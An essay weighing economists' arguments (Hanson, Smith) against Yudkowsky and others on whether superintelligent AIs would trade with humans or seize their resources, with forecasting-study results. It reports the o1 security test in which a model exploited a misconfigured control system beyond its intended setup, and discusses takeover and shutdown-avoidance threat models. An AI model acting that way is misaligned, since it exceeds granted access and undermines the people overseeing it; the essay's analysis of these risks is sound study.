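Together these arguments make up the economists' case that stronger AIs would let humans live and pay them. The case combines two claims that people often merge: that trade benefits both parties when each respects the other's property, and that the stronger party will respect the weaker party's property. Economists can prove the first claim under fairly general assumptions, though the weaker party's gain may be tiny. They can support the second only with history and theories about institutions.

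### Choosing a country to retire in

In October 2009, Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted robots that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Two dozen experts at a workshop around the same time were happy to have very capable robots, but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values.

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that both groups had missed the point. If you had to move to another country, he wrote, you would look for one where people wanted your skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. You wouldn't look for stupid, sickly neighbours or study a survey of the inhabitants' values. If you were retiring, your skills would matter less, but you would still want protection from theft.

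Hanson thought the first choice resembled the early period of AI, when people and machines could be useful partners. Retirement resembled the later period, when AIs are vastly more capable and humans have little to sell. People would live on what they owned, and in such a rich world even a modest income should buy a comfortable place to watch from. Hanson's argument about this later period, which worries Yudkowsky most, therefore relies on property rather than human labour.

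Robin Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a 2010 post on Overcoming Bias, replied to the philosopher David Chalmers, who expected humans to die out eventually if a powerful AI was merely neutral about their existence. Hanson saw three reasons to fear strangers: an old instinct, the prospect that richer people will outbid you, and war or theft. He dismissed the instinct as out of date, because contracts and treaties let people live in peace with foreigners whose values they don't share. He thought shared values could make the bidding worse, since rich newcomers who also like sea views would compete with you for the houses that have them.

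War and theft remained a danger, so Hanson argued against treating humans and AIs as separate groups. He thought they should live intermingled, and that AIs should use the same institutions to keep the peace with humans as with each other. This would give AIs a selfish reason to protect humans. An AI that owns property needs courts to stop other AIs from robbing it, and if those courts don't distinguish between humans and AIs, robbing humans would weaken the AI's own protection.

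Savings could also matter a great deal in a fast-growing economy. If the economy and a person's savings both doubled every month, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. Someone whose wage had fallen to nothing could live on that unless land and food prices had risen just as quickly. Hanson's insurance against sudden job loss was meant for people who had no savings.

One reader objected that if engineers can make AIs obey the law, they can presumably give them other values too. Hanson could answer that the law also restrains people who don't value it, because others enforce it, but this requires someone strong enough to enforce it against an AI. Another reader wrote that the law would have to prevent any one party from gaining central power, as armed elites had done for most of the past 6,000 years. An AI that had outstripped the rest of the world in a foom would have no reason to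 fear a court, so Hanson's case for law depends on his being right that no single AI would get so far ahead.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes when a powerful AI would gain by taking what a human owns. At first glance, it would do so when

value of the property to the AI − cost of stealing it > value of what the human could produce with it

As AIs improve, they can do more with the same land or energy, so they gain more by taking it from humans, while what they would lose by stealing it stays roughly the same. Humans stay safe only if that loss grows too. Humans probably couldn't impose a large enough loss by themselves, so other AIs would have to want to punish the thief.

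Chalmers's ideal was AIs that we could prove would pass on their benign values forever. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson found contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties far more workable. He pointed to many historical precedents for them. A reader responded that property itself is only a convention, which AIs might not keep.

### An AI doctor and a human doctor

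In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) accepted that AI might become better than humans at every task, but argued that most people might still have well-paid jobs, many much like today's. His reason was comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both parties even if one is better at everything, because their opportunity costs differ. The opportunity cost of doing something is the value of the best alternative you give up.

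Smith's first example, which he traced to the economist Paul Samuelson, was an investor who types faster than any secretary. The investor still hires a secretary because there is only one of him, and typing would take time away from making deals. Smith thought computing power would limit AI in the same way, because however much of it exists, whatever is used for one job can't be used for another.

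A worked example shows where the human's wage comes from. Suppose there are 100 hours of AI computing and 100 hours of human labour. People want 300 medical appointments and as many engineering designs as they can get.

| | Designs per hour | Appointments per hour | Designs given up for each appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI is 40 times better than the humans at engineering and ten times better at medicine. If it handles all 300 medical appointments in 30 hours, it produces 2,800 engineering designs in its other 70 hours, and the humans add 100, for a total of 2,900. If the humans handle 100 of the appointments instead, the AI needs only 20 hours for the rest and produces 3,200 designs in its other 80. People get the same medical care and 300 more designs.

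Both sides gain from this arrangement at any price between one and four designs per appointment. Because the AI still handles some of the appointments, competition sets the price at four. A human doctor then earns four designs an hour, while an hour of computing earns 40. The human wage is a tenth of the price of computing because an hour of computing replaces ten hours of a doctor's work. In general,

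w ≤ c / a

where w is the hourly wage, c is the price of an hour of AI computing, and a is the number of human hours it replaces at the job where the human is least far behind. Nobody will pay a person more than it would cost to have an AI do the same work equally well.

Smith expected c to be high. He argued that if AI makes society fabulously rich, people will bid up the price of its best uses, making AI too valuable to use for routine medical appointments. With income at $10 million per person, he wrote, people would readily pay a human doctor $2,000.

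### When computing gets cheap

Many readers told Smith that computing would become almost free. He answered that no amount of abundance could eliminate comparative advantage, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for AI, so the opportunity cost of using AI would keep rising.

The best reply came from a reader of Noahpinion, who imagined an AI that costs a cent an hour to run and can make $1,000 an hour trading shares. Its owners will start more copies, but there isn't enough money in share trading for a billion copies to make $1,000 an hour each. Once another trader would earn less than the $100 an hour an AI doctor could make, the owners start running AI doctors, and keep adding them until one more would earn only a cent an hour. A human doctor could then compete only by charging less than a cent an hour.

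Smith was right that the opportunity cost never reaches zero. But if owners can keep adding computing power, competition between them pushes c down towards the cost of supplying another hour of computing. Suppose this cost starts at $200 and halves every year, and an hour of computing replaces ten hours of human work. Suppose also that a worker works eight hours a day and needs $20 a day to survive.

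| Years from now | Cost of an hour of computing | Highest hourly wage | Highest pay for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 | $20 | $160 |
| 2 | $50 | $5 | $40 |
| 3 | $25 | $2.50 | $20 |
| 4 | $12.50 | $1.25 | $10 |
| 10 | $0.20 | $0.02 | $0.16 |

The wage falls below subsistence after the third year. In the tenth year, comparative advantage still holds because an employer would gain by hiring the worker for a cent an hour, but the worker would starve on that wage.

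These figures may be too gloomy, because AI would also make food and housing cheaper. Counting physical resources instead of dollars gets round the problem. Suppose that AIs and people both need only energy, at a price of q per kilowatt-hour. An AI uses A kilowatt-hours to do an hour of human work, and keeping a worker alive takes H kilowatt-hours for every hour worked. Then

highest wage = q·A, and cost of living = q·H

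The price of energy cancels out, so the worker can live on the wage only if A is at least as large as H. A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, which is 0.3 kilowatt-hours for each hour of an eight-hour working day. H is higher than this because growing and transporting food takes much more energy than the food contains. An AI that needed less energy than H would cost less to run than the worker costs to feed.

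A critic in the discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless* argued that humans would have a comparative advantage only in theory, and that in practice it would make more sense to turn the resources that sustain them into more AI labour. Another participant replied that running out of jobs needn't be bad, because so much automation would make people far richer on average. Average wealth would rise, but only people who own a share of the new wealth or receive one from the government would benefit.

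The cap also doesn't apply where customers specifically want a human, as they may in sport, entertainment or companionship. *On comparative advantage and AGI* accepts that such jobs may survive, but points out that people still keep horses for fun, though far fewer than before the car. The principle doesn't ensure that there will be enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or that they will pay enough to live on. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that people could keep their comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks but earn a fraction of today's wages.

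### Who keeps computing scarce?

Smith had anticipated much of this. He wrote that comparative advantage protects people only if AI faces a limit that humans don't, and that energy isn't such a limit, because humans need it too. The owners of AI might bid up energy prices until ordinary people couldn't afford food.

One of his two reasons for hope was Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. This suggested to him that computing would stay scarce for reasons other than energy. But Rock's Law only describes the cost of factories. Computing became vastly cheaper over the decades in which chip factories became more expensive, because each generation of factories produced so much more of it.

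His other reason was that governments would step in before people starved. He gave this reason more weight when he reposted the essay in 2026. In the introduction to the new version, Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he says most readers wrongly thought he was promising good jobs whatever happened. He had meant that such jobs were possible if something limited AI but not people. He now wants laws to keep data centres from using too much land and energy, though he doesn't think they need to go as far as the hard cap that US senator Bernie Sanders has proposed.

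So Smith's conclusion depends on politics. People will keep good wages if they stay powerful enough to reserve resources for themselves. He also assumed that humans own the AIs, though he listed three worries: inequality, the difficulty of retraining, and that AIs might successfully demand ownership. Mowshowitz's objection to Cowen, that good outcomes need particular things to go right, also applies to Smith, whose theory of wages gives no reason to expect humans to keep that ownership.

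Good wages in the meantime would be weak evidence of what comes later. Smith recommends a formal model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. As he describes it, human labour stays highly complementary to machines until they take over the last task, and then wages suddenly collapse, though not to zero. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* gives an example from the earlier stage, in which AI reads the scans while a radiologist talks to patients and judges whether an abnormality needs treatment. The example is plausible for AI with gaps in its abilities, but Smith was writing about AI that has none. When a reader hoped that unusual cases would keep humans busy, Second Thoughts replied that an AI that is better at every task must be better at those too.

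### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay is about what happens if AIs don't respect property. He was answering people who want to speed up AI and who say that the solar system is so big that superintelligences will leave Earth alone. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would cost it only a tiny share of the Sun's light. With r for Earth's radius and d for its distance from the Sun, the share is

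πr² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compared the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. He argued that just because Arnault could easily afford to give someone $77 doesn't mean he will.

Humans might instead try to buy the sunlight, which Yudkowsky compares to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if the biscuit were worth $77 to him, Arnault could buy one for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky accepts the principle of comparative advantage and works through an example in which two countries trade hot dogs for buns. The country that makes both faster saves one hour of work out of 26, and the other saves five out of 50.

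Yudkowsky objects that the calculation assumes both countries' existence. If the stronger country can also take the weaker one's land, it will compare what it gains from trade with what it could produce on that land. A superintelligence would likewise compare what humans could pay for Earth's sunlight with what it could make from the same light. He thought it would be rather odd if humans made better use of it.

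Yudkowsky's argument is a sound reply to anyone who thinks comparative advantage guarantees human survival. It doesn't refute Smith, who assumed that humans own the AIs. It also doesn't answer Hanson's argument, because Yudkowsky doesn't consider in the essay whether other AIs would punish the one that took the light.

Sparing Earth would take so small a share of an AI's resources that the AI would need to care about humans only very slightly to do it. Eight billion human bodies at 100 watts each use 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so easily, but he argues that their survival would depend almost entirely on whether it wanted to, and hardly at all on the size of the solar system.

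He added that Arnault's whole fortune would buy only about two billion random things at $77 each, so any particular thing would probably not be among them. The comparison is less convincing for AIs trained on human writing, since humans are not a random thing for them to care about. But an AI could care about humans in some way without leaving them free or well.

### Would it want Earth's resources?

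Smith has a different reason to expect coexistence. He thinks a superintelligence might not want much from us. In *My thoughts on AI safety* (December 2025), he granted that a superintelligence might kill everyone and that no law of nature rules this out, but said he wasn't very afraid of it. He compared people asking what a superintelligence might do to ants wondering, five million years ago, what humans would do to their anthills. A few months later, he told Shapira in an interview, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, that a superintelligence would have "so little reason to kill us". He also expected many superintelligences rather than one.

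The ants are an awkward comparison for him because humans have little reason to exterminate ants, yet builders destroy anthills when they pour foundations. But ants as a whole have survived humanity very well. A stronger party that isn't hostile could therefore either destroy the weaker one or leave it to survive, and the outcome depends a lot on how much of the planet the stronger party wants to use.

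Smith and Shapira debated the question that same December, in an episode of Shapira's *Doom Debates* released on 5 January. Smith put the chance of human extinction at 0.1%. He raised his overall figure in 2026 because of what people might do with AI agents, but his estimate of the risk from superintelligence hardly changed. Shapira later said that they disagreed mainly about jobs and about whether an AI that nobody had built to be good would modify itself to be good, or at least harmless. The episode's notes list a "Stoner AI" theory, apparently a version of this self-modification idea, in which a mind that can rewrite itself ends up content and idle.

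Yudkowsky had already argued against hoping for an easygoing AI. If OpenAI built one that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he argued, the company would call it a failure and build another. Laziness may not last either, because a lazy person who could create hard-working servants might do so. These arguments hold even if most superintelligences are idle, because a single ambitious one is enough to use up the sunlight.

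Yudkowsky's evidence was a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. Testers asked the model to break into a server and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the server failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the server with a command that printed the text. Yudkowsky concluded that training an AI to solve hard problems also makes it tenacious. The test supports that conclusion, but it is weak evidence that such an AI would go on to collect resources without limit, because the model was pursuing the goal the testers had given it and stopped once it had the text.

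### Horses, colonies and rich neighbours

Both sides cite horses. Hanson noted in 2010 that most horses couldn't earn a subsistence wage after the car arrived. Smith explained that feed had become cheaper, but that city land and human care were worth more in other uses. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling carts, so their history shows that a comparative advantage doesn't guarantee enough income to live on. But horses never owned land or shares and couldn't go to court, so their history can't show what would happen to people who have property and legal rights.

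Yudkowsky's example of the Native Americans tests whether a stronger party respects property. They had land, goods that Europeans wanted and, later, treaties. Europeans traded with them for furs but also took their land. The settlers had courts that protected their property from one another, so a legal system can work well for the strong while excluding the weak. This is the most serious historical objection to Hanson, whose remedy depends on AIs not excluding humans from the legal protections they give one another.

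Smith mentions two cases in which markets moved resources away from people who needed them. Farms take most of the water from the Colorado River, and nearby households sometimes run short. In India in the late 1800s, growing cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions. India was under British rule, so the famine doesn't clearly show what markets do when everyone's property is secure, but it does suggest that people can starve because richer buyers outbid them, even if nobody robs them.

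The economists' best evidence is how rich and poor people live together now. Smith points out that some worker in the developed world is probably worse than you at every job and still makes a decent living. Hanson observes that people benefit when distant foreigners get rich, and that trade and treaties keep the peace between nations with very different values. These cases show that large differences in productivity are compatible with peace. But the worker can vote, and an employer can't copy himself to fill every job, however rich he is. A rich country that invaded a poor one would have to send its own people to fight and govern, and might face sanctions from other countries. A superintelligence could use its own robots for much of that work, and the humans it attacked might have no allies except other AIs.

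## Where the two sides talked past each other

Smith and Yudkowsky could both be right about trade with AIs, because only Smith assumes that humans own the AIs. Much of the argument since 2008 has involved similar differences in assumptions. Hanson and Yudkowsky noticed this early. In December 2008, near the end of their debate, they tried to work out why weeks of posts had brought them no closer to agreement.

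### Looking for the real disagreement

Yudkowsky's *Is That Your True Rejection?* opens with people who dismissed his ideas about superintelligence because he had no PhD. He thought it would be a mistake to get one to satisfy them, because the reason people give for rejecting an idea may not be their real one. In a comment on the post, Hanson doubted that there had to be a single true objection. He wrote that an estimate can combine many factors, and that it is reasonable to include what people with PhDs say about a claim.

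Two days later, in a post that he and Hanson later reprinted, Yudkowsky guessed why they disagreed. To him, Hanson's models of the future seemed to contain "little black boxes", agents much like humans but cheaper and more numerous. Yudkowsky wanted to open the box and ask what happens when someone enlarges, redesigns or speeds up the brain inside. He argued that adding people is no substitute, since ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years.

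Hanson answered that economists can't tell, to a first approximation, whether the agents in their models are AIs or humans. The simplest models already assume agents who live forever, know everything and make no mental mistakes. He thought his framework also included bigger brains and better software, as "mind parts" that firms could improve and sell. Yudkowsky thought Hanson had left out the decisive factor, while Hanson thought he had included it under another name.

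Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued over a speed of AI growth that Yudkowsky's case didn't require. In *What Core Argument?*, Hanson took him to be predicting that an AI would grow by over twenty orders of magnitude in roughly a week, which is about sixty doublings, or one every three hours. Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth (7 to 20 doublings) before it had nanotechnology, and more after that. The next day he added that a foom lasting two years would serve his core argument just as well. Hanson's doubts about the one-week timescale therefore didn't address much of Yudkowsky's case, though Yudkowsky had prompted them by writing of weeks and hours.

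Hanson and Yudkowsky did find the same crux, though neither had a way to measure it in 2008. Hanson suspected that the dispute came down to how powerful architecture is in AI, and how quickly anyone could find many insights about it. Yudkowsky had just spent a day asking himself how much of the AI problem reduces to large insights and how much is unavoidable detail. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it a million times as effective. He thought even that was nowhere near enough to take over the world, and he had seen nothing like it in AI research.

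### Trends against mechanisms

Hanson began with what economies have done, and Yudkowsky with how a self-improving mind would work. The later quarrel over reference classes was partly the same dispute. One of Yudkowsky's examples concerned Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power. Let S be the speed of computers, starting at 1. If human researchers improve them at a steady rate m, S grows exponentially, like the reinvested bond. If the researchers are themselves software running on those computers, they speed up as well:

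dS/dt = m·S², so S = 1 / (1 − m·t)

With a doubling time of eighteen months, m is about 0.46 a year, and speed becomes infinite after 26 months. Yudkowsky meant his version to apply only for as long as Moore's Law would otherwise have continued.

Hanson objected that anyone can get infinity in an equation like this by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. In real economies, he wrote, dozens of factors speed each other up at once, and the total usually still grows exponentially. That is a good reason to distrust the equation, but his evidence came from economies where researchers' brains ran at a constant speed, and in the equation that speed increases.

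They came closer to a direct exchange when they discussed flaws in human thinking. Yudkowsky argued that there are so many visible flaws that an AI could go well past our level just by correcting them. He said scientists spend most of their mental effort on red herrings, silly ideas and daily life, and guessed that avoiding this would make the thinking part of science at least a thousand times faster. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. He was right that improvement could be hard even where there is room for it, but the trend in world output doesn't show that it is.

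### Who has to prove their case

Hanson distrusted what he called "unvetted abstractions". He pointed out that thousands of specialists had spent decades vetting models of economic growth, and thought they were in the best position to judge. Yudkowsky agreed that untested ideas often fail. But Hanson's own paper on growth with machine intelligence was also a new model of something nobody had observed, and Yudkowsky suspected that Hanson held him to a higher standard of proof because Hanson disliked his conclusions for other reasons. Yudkowsky added that the specialists had experience only with humans.

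Hanson and Yudkowsky then looked for a referee. Yudkowsky suggested the economist James Miller, who had written a guest post for the debate. Hanson thought Miller had done little research on growth and proposed his own colleague Garrett Jones, who had seen and liked Hanson's paper. They settled for a reply from Jones, which Hanson emailed to Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky also tried to reverse the burden of proof with what he called an "antiprediction". A lottery player might put his odds at fifty-fifty because he will either win or lose. Telling him that he won't win sounds like a bold forecast, but it needs no special evidence. Yudkowsky thought the same was true of his claim about takeoff. A processor running at two billion cycles a second performs about 10¹⁵ operations in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. He argued that the range between those numbers is a narrow target, so takeoff would probably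 take less than a week or more than a century.

A lottery has a known number of tickets, but nobody knows how to spread probability over possible takeoffs. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires giving each power of ten similar weight, but Norton's example of a glass of water and wine shows that no choice of weights is neutral.

The burden of proof came up again in 2023. The signatories of the pause letter wanted developers to show that their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt, while Cowen wanted the people who feared AI to produce a model. The two sides rarely argued directly about which mistake would be worse, holding back a safe technology or building a deadly one, even though who should have to prove their case depends on that rather than on facts about AI.

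### Which AI, and which question

In March 2023, Alexander asked Cowen for a probability of extinction. Cowen replied in part that chatbots were popular, cheap to run and useful. Alexander could have agreed with all three points, because he was worried about far more capable systems.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, shows how much the choice of system matters. It reports the chance that experts gave to an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

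| Catastrophe by | Slow progress, median expert | Rapid progress, median expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

One person could say 2% and another 10%, and they might disagree only about which AI they had in mind.

Cowen and Alexander were answering different questions. Alexander wanted to know how likely doom was, and Cowen mostly explained why people should go ahead with AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky had a similar misunderstanding in 2008. In *Two Visions Of Heritage*, Hanson described a future in which competition keeps changing values, and Yudkowsky asked what would be good about that future if almost nobody in it shared Hanson's values. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. This didn't answer Yudkowsky's question, because a correct forecast can still describe something worth preventing.

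Hanson in turn misread what Yudkowsky wanted, describing the plan as building "a God to rule us all" that would love whatever its makers told it to love. Yudkowsky answered that, as he had been saying for years, an AI should work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, and programmers must not give it their own values.

### Why Aumann's theorem didn't help

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* states the game theorist Robert Aumann's theorem that rational agents with the same prior beliefs and common knowledge of each other's estimates must have identical estimates. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Their estimates can't differ because a careful person's opinion is itself evidence.

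Yudkowsky explained this with a coin in *The Mechanics of Disagreement*. Someone has tossed a fair coin, and you have evidence that favours heads by four to one, so you say 80%. Another person has separate evidence, hears your figure and replies 25%, which is odds of 1:3. If they took your evidence at face value, then

4:1 × 1:12 = 1:3

so their own evidence must favour tails by twelve to one. If you trust them, you should now say 25% too.

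Suppose they think you are overconfident and treat your evidence as only 2:1. Their own evidence must then favour tails by six to one, because 2:1 × 1:6 gives their odds of 1:3, or a 25% chance of heads. If you still believe your evidence is worth 4:1, the combined odds are 4:6, or 40%. The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust your judgement.

Hanson and Yudkowsky each knew the other's view, but neither fully trusted how the other had reached it. Yudkowsky wrote that when two people argue about whether to trust each other's reasoning, the argument "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise", so in practice they go back to arguing about the subject itself. He listed reasons people give for holding out, such as that the other person clearly hasn't taken their arguments into account, and noted that creationists say the same about scientists. Hanson added that if you trusted an opponent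 to hold out only for such a reason, their persistence would be evidence against your view, and you should give way.

The theorem also assumes identical priors, which is doubtful for people who disagree about what economic history can tell us about AI. The disagreement didn't come from ignorance of the theorem. Cowen and Hanson had already written about when honest people can disagree, and the acknowledgements of their paper, *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), thank both Yudkowsky and Caplan.

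### Guessing at motives

Mowshowitz offered a different explanation in *The Dial of Progress*, which he discussed on EconTalk (2023) that June. He wanted to understand why Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen, whom he considered brilliant and well-meaning, made what he thought were terrible arguments about AI. He suggested that they see politics as a single dial, with progress at one end and stagnation at the other. In this view, housing, energy, medicine and AI all share the dial, and the public can't understand making an exception for one of them. Any warning about AI therefore pushes society towards stagnation in everything, so the right response is to cheer for progress and not worry about whether each argument is sound.

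Mowshowitz's best evidence was an exchange from March 2020. Hanson wanted to let small groups choose to catch Covid deliberately, in isolation. Cowen said this would amount in practice to letting the virus spread, because governments could send only very blunt messages. Cowen clearly does think about politics this way, but he said so openly, as an argument about policy, and the exchange doesn't show that he makes arguments he disbelieves. Mowshowitz considered his own theory incomplete, and said that if there really were only one dial, he would turn it all the way up despite the danger from AI.

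The economists' side makes a similar charge, that group loyalty sustains the worry. Cowen hinted at this when he made fun of arguments built on old LessWrong concepts, and in August 2026 he doubted that people who wouldn't buy puts really believed in doom. In 2008 Hanson had made a charge closer to vanity, writing that Yudkowsky's scenario flattered "Einstein wannabes" by making people with deep insights more valuable than ever. Yudkowsky suspected that emotion also drove Hanson's dislike of his plans, and accepted that Hanson could suspect the same of him.

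Hanson had warned about this habit before the debate began. Econlib (2007) quotes him saying that each side in a controversy needs a theory of the other's bias, because observers would otherwise wonder why reasonable people disagree. He thought people weren't critical enough of these theories. Even if both charges here were true, they wouldn't weaken Cowen's argument about China or Yudkowsky's about incomplete goals.

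### An experiment in finding the cruxes

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks in which experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, failed to persuade each other about AI. Alexander suggested in July 2023 that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments. By then the institute had already tried again with fewer people, who each spent more time on the question. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

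Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI took part in an eight-week project in April and May 2023. They read, argued online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31. The participants' main task was to find questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

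| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
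| Extinction, or another severe harm from AI, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two sides' estimates moved slightly closer, but little of that change came from persuasion. Of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4.

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This average weights each possible answer by its probability, so a shocking result could move people much more. But the participants evidently expected nearly all of their 2023 disagreement to remain in 2030.

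The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried experts cared most about progress in alignment, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects, which bloggers discuss constantly, would not have changed either group's views much. These differences reflected the same division as between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the worried experts started from what happened to other species when humans arrived.

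One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. This gives some support to the charge of group loyalty, though the charge applies to both sides. Rosenberg and colleagues thought a more likely explanation was that people would treat a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence.

Some of the sceptics gave the risk a low probability but still took it seriously. One thought the right policies would be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. In Jones's model, people can agree on the risk and still want different policies, so narrowing the gap between the two sides' probabilities might matter less than the bloggers assumed.

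The study was small, and the researchers chose participants for their disagreement. But the earlier tournament was much larger, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion there hardly changed either side's views, despite rewards for sharing persuasive arguments.

### What the institute found later

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with results on four AI benchmarks, including a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were more sceptical,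 did so by more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters again did worse than experts in the following period.

The experts' good record on short-term benchmarks is not yet a reason to trust their views on doom by 2100 over the other group's. Across all 38 questions with known answers, including some on climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no relation to their views on long-term risk.

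Experts' and superforecasters' views of AI's importance have since moved closer together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and the rise of humans is level 10. In nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. However, these ratings don't measure how dangerous the panellists think AI is.

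Yudkowsky remarked that Hanson's view had "a distinctly economic zeitgeist". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) finds no systematic differences between the forecasts of the economists and computer scientists on its panel. Being an economist is therefore a poor explanation of why Hanson, Cowen and Caplan worry less, at least where the disagreement is about the pace of AI.

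Forecasters may soon be able to search for cruxes much more easily. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Finding cruxes requires conditional forecasts, such as how much the chance of catastrophe would change if METR found in 2029 that an AI could avoid shutdown. Researchers still have to find out how well AI makes these forecasts.

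## Who changed their mind, and why

The forecasters in the 2023 experiment hardly changed their minds after eight weeks of structured argument. The bloggers have been arguing for much longer, and several have changed theirs. The economists have changed their minds most about what AI can do. Someone can revise that view without thinking AI more dangerous, and can revise their view of either its abilities or its dangers without wanting a different policy.

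| Person | Date | Stated risk | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | March 2023 | 33% | AI causes human extinction |
| Alexander | 2024 | 20% | AI destroys all humans before 2100 |
| Alexander | June 2026 | 20% | The first AIs too powerful to stop want to eliminate humanity |
| Hanson | April 2023 | Much less than 1% | A foom |
| Hanson | 2024 | Below 1% | Doom |
| Mowshowitz | September 2025 | 70% | Doom |
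| Smith | December 2025 | 0.1% | Human extinction |
| Smith | Early 2026 | About 10% | Extinction or the collapse of civilisation |
| Yudkowsky | Latest figure | Above 95% | Doom |

Caplan and Cowen have given no number. Smith's figure rose and Alexander's fell, though in both cases the event being estimated changed too.

### Smith and the machine that only talks

In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, Smith (2023) accepted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do everything humans can, might one day kill us all. But he thought the fluency of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, misled people. We assume that someone who talks well can also plan, tell fact from fantasy and look after their own interests, because these abilities come together in humans. He thought LLMs could talk well but had none of the other abilities. They ran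 only when somebody prompted them, and he doubted that they had brought AGI any closer.

He then listed the ways humanity could die quickly, such as nuclear war, bioweapons and killer robots, and asked what a chatbot could add to each. He argued that nobody would be silly enough to let a chatbot decide whether to launch missiles. It could teach terrorists to make weapons, but only from published material they could find with a search engine. It might talk people into destroying themselves, but cults and despots already do that, and a rogue chatbot would probably cause some smaller harm first and alert everyone to the danger.

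Smith also quoted a scenario, partly Yudkowsky's, in which AIs steal money, trick a laboratory into making a dangerous germ and pay somebody to release it. He answered that no AI yet built could do most of this.

Readers objected that people in AI safety feared what such rapid progress would lead to, and that few of them expected the chatbots of 2023 to destroy the world. This was a good objection, because nearly all of Smith's reassurance depended on the limits of the systems he could see in March 2023.

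Smith, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, explained in February 2026 what he had missed. He still thought he had been right about chatbots. But code is also a language, and an easy one for a machine to learn because it can run a program to see whether it works. LLMs had therefore learned to write software and carry out long tasks as agents. Smith called this a big miss and said he probably should have seen it coming. (He had sounded gloomier in another post that month, but he blamed that partly on his rabbit being ill.)

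He ranked a robot army last among his new fears, because an AI would need to control mines, chip factories and robot factories before it could do without people. He also still expected such an advanced AI to prefer coexistence.

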